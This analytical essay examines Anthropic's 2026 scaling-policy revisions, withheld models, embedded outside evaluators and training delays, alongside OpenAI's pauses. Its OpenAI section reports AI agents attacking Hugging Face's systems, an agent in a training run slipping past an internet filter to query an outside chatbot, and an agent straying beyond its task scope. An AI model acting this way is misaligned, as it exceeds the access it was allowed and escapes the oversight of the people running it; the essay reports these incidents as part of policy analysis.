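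Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Including training made the promise much more demanding, because a company that stops training may fall behind, while one that only delays a release can keep working on the next model.

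Anthropic (2026) later explained that, in making this promise alone, it had hoped its own teams would take safeguards seriously because they couldn't launch a model without them. It also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies in a "race to the top", and that lawmakers would turn those policies into law. When a model reached a dangerous level of capability, Anthropic hoped to have evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It already suspected that it couldn't manage the strictest safeguards alone, but hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed them.

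Anthropic's hope of persuading others resembles the situation in Hermalin's model, where a leader who knows more than the followers must make a sacrifice to be believed, but the promise's effect inside the company doesn't depend on rivals. Anthropic gave this account while explaining why it was dropping the promise, so it may make the company's 2023 reasoning look tidier than it was.

### How the trigger changed before 2026

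The first version already had an exit clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The example given was a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent.

In October 2024 Anthropic made the clause much broader. It could now lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It promised that in that case it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

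The same revision changed what would lead to stricter safeguards in the first place. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists several changes:

- A model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically. It led to more testing instead.
- Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.
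- Staff no longer relied on tests fixed in advance. They had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.
- Improvements made after a model's main training could build up for six months, instead of three, before a full round of testing was due.

Some of these changes loosened the policy, but requiring a positive case made it stricter in one respect, because doubt now counted against the model. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model posed little biological risk, though it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

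Anthropic therefore applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous material in users' requests and the model's answers. The safeguards were ready in time, so no pause was necessary, and Anthropic describes their cost to the company as reasonable.

Anthropic says the policy made it develop these safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the work on version 3.0, agrees and thinks researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Both have an interest in saying so, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. The claim is still plausible, because the safeguards needed work from many departments with other priorities, and a public promise gave managers a reason to insist on that work.

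The episode gave less support to the hope that Anthropic could persuade others. Evidence that left Anthropic unsure was unlikely to convince a rival, and a precaution that is easy to take is weak evidence of danger.

### What version 3.0 dropped and what replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It dropped its general promise that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It also turned the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

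In the policy's section on novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends much more than it plans to do itself. For a model that could help experts develop weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, it recommends that the developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal the model. This would probably require security that can withstand state-backed hackers. Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. The difference is a rough measure of what Anthropic gave up. It can't be exact because, as Williams and Freund note, the company had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards it was abandoning.

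Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which the company calls ambitious but achievable and says are not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

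One goal in Anthropic's Roadmap was to build an internal method that found ways round its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A non-binding goal can evidently still lead a company to act, although Anthropic chose this goal and judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

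### How Anthropic's lead enters the decision

Anthropic didn't remove every promise to delay. An appendix to version 3.0 sets out three situations in which its duties depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Clear evidence about competitors | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
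| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence about all of them | To match or exceed their overall level of safety, and to delay until it does |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about the safeguard | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

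Suppose Anthropic needs six months to finish a safeguard and is four months ahead of its nearest rival. Under the old promise, it would have waited six months unless it used the exit clause. Under the new one, it can resume once its lead is no longer significant, which would happen in less than four months, before the safeguard is finished. The leading team in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues is in the same position, because its lead limits how many precautions it can take. Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new promise would seldom produce a long delay.

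Neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic is level with two rivals and only one of them is careful, which may well be the most likely situation. In 2025, uncertainty about a model led to stricter safeguards, but under the appendix Anthropic doesn't have to wait if it is uncertain about its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation described in the appendix applies. Karnofsky regards the appendix mainly as a statement of intentions and expects it to have little effect, good or bad.

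### The case for dropping the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the main argument in remarks to TIME magazine, quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*. He said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic adds that the least careful developers would then set the pace, while responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

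In the racing example, a lone pledge could make disaster less or more likely, depending on how careful the new leader was. Karnofsky expects a bad outcome because he thinks some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that in the political climate of 2026 it would make Anthropic look alarmist and probably help its rivals recruit and raise money. In terms of the decision rule, he expects no rival to match the pledge and *s*, the competitive gain, to be negative. He accepts that a lone pause might be right in other circumstances, but doubts that anyone could define them well enough in advance.

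The argument is strong against an unconditional promise, but Anthropic's promise had an exit clause. The October 2024 clause would have let Anthropic continue if a careless rival had caught up. Defenders of dropping the promise altogether need to explain why relying on the clause would have been worse.

Their best answer is that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If staff concluded that a model had crossed a high threshold, the company would have to adopt a very expensive safeguard or pause, so they were under pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think it led to unreasonable decisions. The exit clause wouldn't have removed the problem. Williams and Freund argue that using it would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim that its models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot.

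Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an openly weaker policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also think Anthropic could have promised more, for example by guaranteeing minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither measure would have required a pause, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

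### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics say Anthropic kept the promise only until it was about to hurt its business. Futurism conceded that Anthropic's reasoning might be partly true but called it a spurious justification, since a company can lead by example without controlling its competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including the promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

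The timing supports them. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore never used its exit clause, which would have required it to lobby for regulation because of a specific rival's conduct. It rewrote the policy first, so there was never a breach to condemn. A government in Melnick and Smith's shaming model doesn't have that option.

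The pattern also fits the earlier formula for the best size of a pledge, in which a company promises less as it becomes more likely to have to act on the promise. In 2023 the higher safety levels were far off. By early 2026, according to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach those levels within two years.

Still, "never a commitment" goes too far, because Anthropic did the work that ASL-3 required and has kept those safeguards. It is fairer to say that the policy committed Anthropic to safeguards it could feasibly implement, while the promise to pause was closer to a statement of intent. Many people took the promise to be more than that, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the misunderstanding.

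Karnofsky is probably also the source of a widely repeated remark. Semafor reported that a board member had contrasted the new, more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky used almost the same words in his defence of the change, with "binding" instead of "tying". He wasn't one of the six directors Anthropic listed when it announced Chris Liddell's appointment to the board that February, so Semafor probably got his position wrong, although a director may have written something similar.

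Some critics suspected political pressure. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Amodei until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of Anthropic's technology or risk losing a contract worth up to $200 million. The timing is weak evidence of pressure, because Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before the deadline. Dropping the pause also didn't give the Pentagon what it wanted, since the dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

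### The conditional position of June 2026

Anthropic discussed a pause again in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that help develop their successors. Tastan Sevinc reported that the company expected to slow or pause its most advanced work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Anthropic said only that it expected to pause if the others did, which is not strictly a promise. It did not promise to pause alone or to go first, and it did not reinstate its old promise.

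The June essay added something to the February appendix. Under the appendix, Anthropic would delay only until its safeguards were as good as those of its careful competitors, so it would have no reason to wait if they already were. The essay's position concerns a joint slowdown, which could apply to Anthropic however good its safeguards were. Anthropic didn't replace the appendix with this position, since the contents page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still lists the commitments related to competitors.

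### Which motive fits?

Of the explanations in the table of predictions, the hope that rivals would match the promise fits best. Anthropic made a promise that would be expensive to keep before its rivals had frameworks, said it wanted them to follow, included an exit clause that depended on what other developers did, and later moved to conditional promises.

But OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. By December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in the policies of seven companies besides Anthropic, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The Seoul commitments may explain some of these, but other companies had made similar promises by the time Anthropic dropped its own. Judging by Kaplan's remarks, Anthropic did so because it expected that the others wouldn't actually stop.

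Anthropic's promise and its withdrawal are also consistent with a hope of influencing the law. Anthropic wanted policies like its own to shape legislation, and it named an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for the change. But a company that had pledged in order to prevent a strict law could also have relaxed its pledge in that climate, so the timing doesn't show which motive was at work. Anthropic's approval of the laws in California, New York and the European Union that require safety frameworks is some evidence that it wasn't trying to prevent a law, though it already had a framework, so those laws required little more of it.

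The other motives explain less. If Anthropic had pledged purely to express its values, it would have had no reason to make the promise depend on rivals. However, the version of that theory in which companies pledge when they expect to sacrifice little does predict that they will retreat as the sacrifice approaches. A company seeking a market advantage should have kept the promise and advertised how it differed from its rivals, unless it expected to lose more from a pause than its reputation was worth. Direct self-protection may help explain why Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, but not why it promised to pause.

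In its documents, Anthropic gave reasons concerning consequences and competition. Whether it was also protecting its revenue can only be inferred. A company worried that careless rivals would take the lead would have dropped the promise, but so would one worried about losing customers, and both would have publicly cited the careless rivals. Telling the two motives apart would require a case in which a pause lost Anthropic sales without giving a careless rival the lead.

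A single case also can't show how often companies keep such promises. Anthropic never reached the point at which it had to pause, so nobody knows whether it would have. Its founders' unusual concern about safety also makes it a poor guide to other developers. And Anthropic didn't need the promise to hold back. Nine months after withdrawing it, the company paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

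## Withheld models, outside evaluators and delayed training in 2026

### Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, it was already holding a model back. The technology blog Tech Trenches quotes an October post on X in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic announced the model in April as Claude Mythos Preview, but called it too dangerous for the public and restricted who could use it.

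Four months is a long time when competitors are this close. But a company can keep using a model it doesn't sell, so Anthropic may have lost revenue while keeping much of its research lead.

Anyone could check that the public couldn't buy Mythos, but it was much harder for outsiders to check how dangerous the model was or how far Anthropic had been ahead of its rivals. The size of the sacrifice is therefore Amodei's own estimate. The public benefit also depended on keeping unauthorized people out, and according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorized group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

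Anthropic may have restricted Mythos to protect itself, because a serious attack carried out with the model would have damaged the company as well as the victims. The restriction may also have been advertising. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also tells customers that it is powerful, and Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI said something similar about GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei led the research team that built it. But four months of lost sales would be expensive advertising, and Amodei wrote about the lost lead only months later. Among rivals, OpenAI came closest to matching the restriction when it shelved a model in September, but it had more pressing reasons.

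### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved Astra model

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The headline of an article linked from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the cancellation to safety worries, because the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

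OpenAI later said the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company gave no figure, and nobody outside it has confirmed one.

Each of these steps followed an accident. The August pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The September pause came after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Even a company that cared only about its finances might have stopped to find out what was going wrong. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a faulty product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to sell it.

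OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence that it is public-spirited, even if it is, because an accident like the one in July would probably lead most developers to pause training whether or not they were public-spirited. If half of all developers are public-spirited, and 90% of them would pause after such an accident compared with 70% of the others, a pause should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that a company is public-spirited from 50% to only 56%. If 30% of public-spirited developers and 5% of the others would pause without an accident, a pause in those circumstances should raise the estimate to 86%. These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones would show that a pause is weaker evidence after an accident.

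Legal exposure is another possible reason. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's November agreements with outside evaluators. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The suit came too late to have prompted the pauses, but OpenAI could have expected legal trouble from July onwards. A company that kept training after its agents had attacked someone else's systems would look worse in court than one that stopped.

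In an interview on 11 September, Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published the first of his two essays on slowing down the next day, so OpenAI was moving towards caution, or at least wanted to appear cautious, before Anthropic gave it an example to follow.

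### Who followed Anthropic on embedded evaluators

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had convinced him companies had to slow down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face breach had shown him how a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

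Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. He said they would sometimes need government help to do this because of legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require other frontier developers to match it.

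The first step is the easiest to take alone, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down, and the second step depends on it. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and in June Anthropic had insisted on verification before it would join a joint pause. It would make sense for a company that wanted a conditional agreement to start by showing how others could check on it. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes another reason Amodei gave for admitting evaluators. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

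Berkowitz's timeline shows that rivals responded within hours. Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 12 September. An hour later Musk, whose company xAI had become SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators of its own. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

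Of the three, only OpenAI made a matching promise. Musk and Hassabis endorsed an idea, which required nothing of their companies. Later that month they and others accepted an outside auditor under the White House Accord, but an auditor can check controls without working inside the company. In the five-developer example, a developer that pledges alone loses 7 and would recover 3 of that if one rival matched it, so Anthropic would still have needed another reason to go first.

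Even that one match may not be wholly Anthropic's doing. METR had already investigated the Hugging Face breach and published its findings in August, and ITPro reports that OpenAI described its new agreements as deepening years of work with outside evaluators. The breach also gave OpenAI good reason to invite more of them in anyway. It is hard to believe that OpenAI would have made this promise that Saturday if Amodei hadn't published his essay, but Anthropic may have changed the promise's date and form more than its substance.

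The promise didn't require much new of Anthropic either. METR staff had been working at the company since 12 August on a study of how far AI was speeding up its research, and METR had reviewed several of its risk reports over the previous year. Both developers that promised embedded evaluators had therefore already worked with METR. This resembles Hale's chain, in which the actors that find it easiest to act move first, and it gives little assurance that the other developers will follow.

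In his November essay, Amodei explained how he expects such practices to spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then almost always become more interested in it. On this account, rivals match the practice because they are losing recruits, not because they have learned something about the danger. The first company can therefore hope to be matched and also gain a competitive advantage, at least until every company has adopted the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which could mislead rivals about what recruits value.

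### How much access the evaluators got

By 15 October six METR employees had Anthropic equipment, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty on narrower terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
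| Access | For METR, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the evaluation |
| Task | For METR, Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices in general | A defined investigation, or two, for each organisation |
| Stated limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Set by what each evaluation needs |
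| Publication | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI expects public reports |

OpenAI divided the work by subject. Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR assesses both alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

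Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the developer they assess or depend on it for money. It has not dealt with another problem reported by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be invited back.

Publication was the hardest point to settle. CNA cites an earlier Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on and ended up with three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first, such as SecureBio, need permission to publish. Those in the second see more and don't need permission, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the third, with access like an employee's and similar rights to publish.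 It can object publicly to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Mowshowitz called the original commitment excellent but complained that it has not been fully kept in practice. In his view, even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, so neither developer has given evaluators the full access it promised. The complaint seems more justified against OpenAI than against Anthropic. A member of Anthropic's risk assessment team may not need to see a model's architecture either, and no ordinary employee could publish criticism of the company without permission. OpenAI has agreed to specific projects and says that more embedded work will come later. Amodei had described a standing team with continuing access, so OpenAI has so far only partly matched that promise.

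The number of evaluators may matter as much as their access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Krell replies that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Evaluators can deter a company from ignoring its promises without reading everything, and in the earlier example of a false pledge they needed only a 60% chance of catching it, but six people may well fall short of that.

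### What METR found inside Anthropic

The study of AI-assisted research gives some idea of what outside access can achieve. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the study began well before the September commitment and is separate from it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

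It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. As a guess, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August the company said publicly that the speedup was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"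 would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the company was on a question that affects how urgently anyone should slow down. No outsider could have discovered this from the published report.

Readers still have to take most of the findings on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and gave commercial sensitivity as a second reason for them.

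The redactions serve both the public interest and Anthropic's own, so it's unclear from them which mattered more to the company. Publishing a recipe for faster AI research would speed up AI development everywhere, and it would also help competitors. But a rival might need the same information to be persuaded of the danger. In Hermalin's model, the leader's sacrifice is useful because followers can see it. When the evidence for a warning stays secret, the warning depends far more on the reputation of those who give it, in this case both METR and Anthropic.

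The report may also put pressure on Anthropic's own policy. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, in her personal reading, the company seemed already to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report itself did not make that finding. Before outsiders had this kind of access, almost no one but Anthropic's staff could have raised the question.

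### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation required higher standards of alignment and security than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that the company would use the delay mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights.

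Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and other safety measures is exempt. He called the waiting period an experiment and said the company might lengthen it. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* notes that he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's own wait. This gap is consistent with the free-rider problem. A developer that waits alone risks falling behind its competitors, which is less of a concern when the law makes them all wait.

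Anthropic took other steps that may burden it more than the delay itself. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The company had also put off full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Global News reports that the extra staff helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which suggests that the work was real and that much needed fixing.

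Amodei stressed that no security incident, nor any credible concern about one, had caused the delay. By the earlier reasoning, that makes the delay better evidence of Anthropic's values than a pause after an accident would be. But the contrast with OpenAI is limited, because Amodei had written in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic too, and that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it.

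Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its initial public offering. Anthropic wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft. It listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

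Tech Trenches describes the two versions as one fact presented to two audiences, as a risk before the listing and as leadership after it. That is fair, but the earlier disclosure also makes the later one more credible. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, as the blog acknowledges, and it would be odd for a company to invent a risk just before asking people for money. The prospectus is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic made up the delay for a headline in late November.

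The reasons Anthropic gave investors fit self-protection better than those it gave the public. According to Tech Trenches' description of the prospectus, the delay was meant to prevent theft of the weights. The essay gives alignment as a second purpose. If Anthropic mainly wanted better security, it might have delayed even if it expected no credit and didn't expect other developers to follow. The 14-day wait is harder to explain this way because it doesn't protect the weights.

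### Can anyone check the dates?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the six weeks on their later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

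METR's report makes this suspicion more plausible but doesn't confirm it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three unreleased models that METR identified. One finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. A company that had finished three models in about four months would have had plenty of work without starting a fourth.

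Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead after such a public statement, somebody would blow the whistle. Many employees would presumably know whether a large training run had started, so lying about it would be risky. But a company can exaggerate a delay by saying it had planned to start in November when that date was never realistic, and a whistleblower would find this harder to expose than a run that had started in December.

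The critics underestimate embedded evaluators as a possible check. Amodei made checking whether a developer keeps its safety commitments part of their job, and METR's staff have access to Anthropic's internal systems. They could look up old schedules and see when training starts. They may not publish what they find, however, since Anthropic might want to redact its training schedules.

The 14-day wait is harder to police than the delay because someone has to decide whether each use of a new model is safety work or capabilities research, and the two overlap. For example, a tool that helps researchers find errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more capable. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases but doesn't say that anyone will check the 14-day wait or publish a record of how staff used the model. Amodei was arguing for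 a law when he wrote in the same essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, but the remark applies equally to his own experiment.

### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, but Lifland (2026) disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where he works, implies that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run without stopping the rest of its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the run should produce a better model than it would have in November.

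The group estimates that the waiting periods would have a larger effect if companies kept to them throughout the period when AI takes over its own development.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

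These figures are medians from wide ranges, and they come from a group that favours a much longer slowdown, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The comparison between the two measures is more useful because it implies that the one that made headlines matters less than the one that sounds trivial.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Six weeks is a large part of the gap between Anthropic and its closest rival, so the delay could be a real sacrifice for the company. The benefit to everyone else depends on how much later dangerous systems arrive, which may be only a few days, and on the value of the better security. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain "even an extra year or two", which is far more than any single developer can provide.

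In another comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley suggests numbers for how Anthropic might weigh a longer delay. Suppose its leaders think that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic keeps its lead and 60% if a rival takes over. A delay that raised the first figure to 82% would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead because of it was below about 9%. At 9%, the overall chance of success is 0.91 × 82% plus 0.09 × 60%, which is again about 80%. A company that cared only about the outcome would therefore keep its delays short.

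The argument depends heavily on the 60%. If a rival would be just as careful, losing the lead would do the world no harm and a much longer delay would make sense. Every developer has reason to believe it is more careful than the others, and the belief is convenient for a company that wants to protect its revenue. The AI Futures Project rejects the reasoning because it thinks making very powerful AI safe will take many years, more than any developer's lead or America's lead over China could provide. It would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

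Anthropic's delay does meet a challenge from David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration. On 12 September he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily rather than wait for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeals would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies already in front. A critic could still reply that two or three days is a small sacrifice for a favourable law, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's customers had to wait very little. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the second.

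In June Anthropic had said only that it expected to slow down if its rivals did. In November it acted first, and the only condition it attached concerned its own progress on safety. That decision is easier to explain if its leaders wanted to set an example, valued caution for its own sake or worried about theft than if they were making a simple bargain with competitors.

### What OpenAI and Google did

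On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, but it didn't announce a delay in response. Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for the industry. The first was to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because even a system that shared human goals might escape human control. These limits could rise over time. The second was that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

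To define the thresholds, OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. According to NDTV Profit, the company calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress on the measure, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. This is the most concrete promise in the statement, and outsiders could at least see whether OpenAI had published the figures.

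The rest is much less definite. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI set no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to commit to the same. No developer would have to act on this until it was close to superintelligence and concluded it could not control the system. OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a careful rival had the same weakness. Amodei's remark that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely is no firmer, since Anthropic would make that judgment itself.

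OpenAI complained in the statement that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. That is the position of a conditional cooperator who can't see what the others are contributing. The complaint may be sincere, but it would also be convenient for a company that wanted its competitors to slow down as well.

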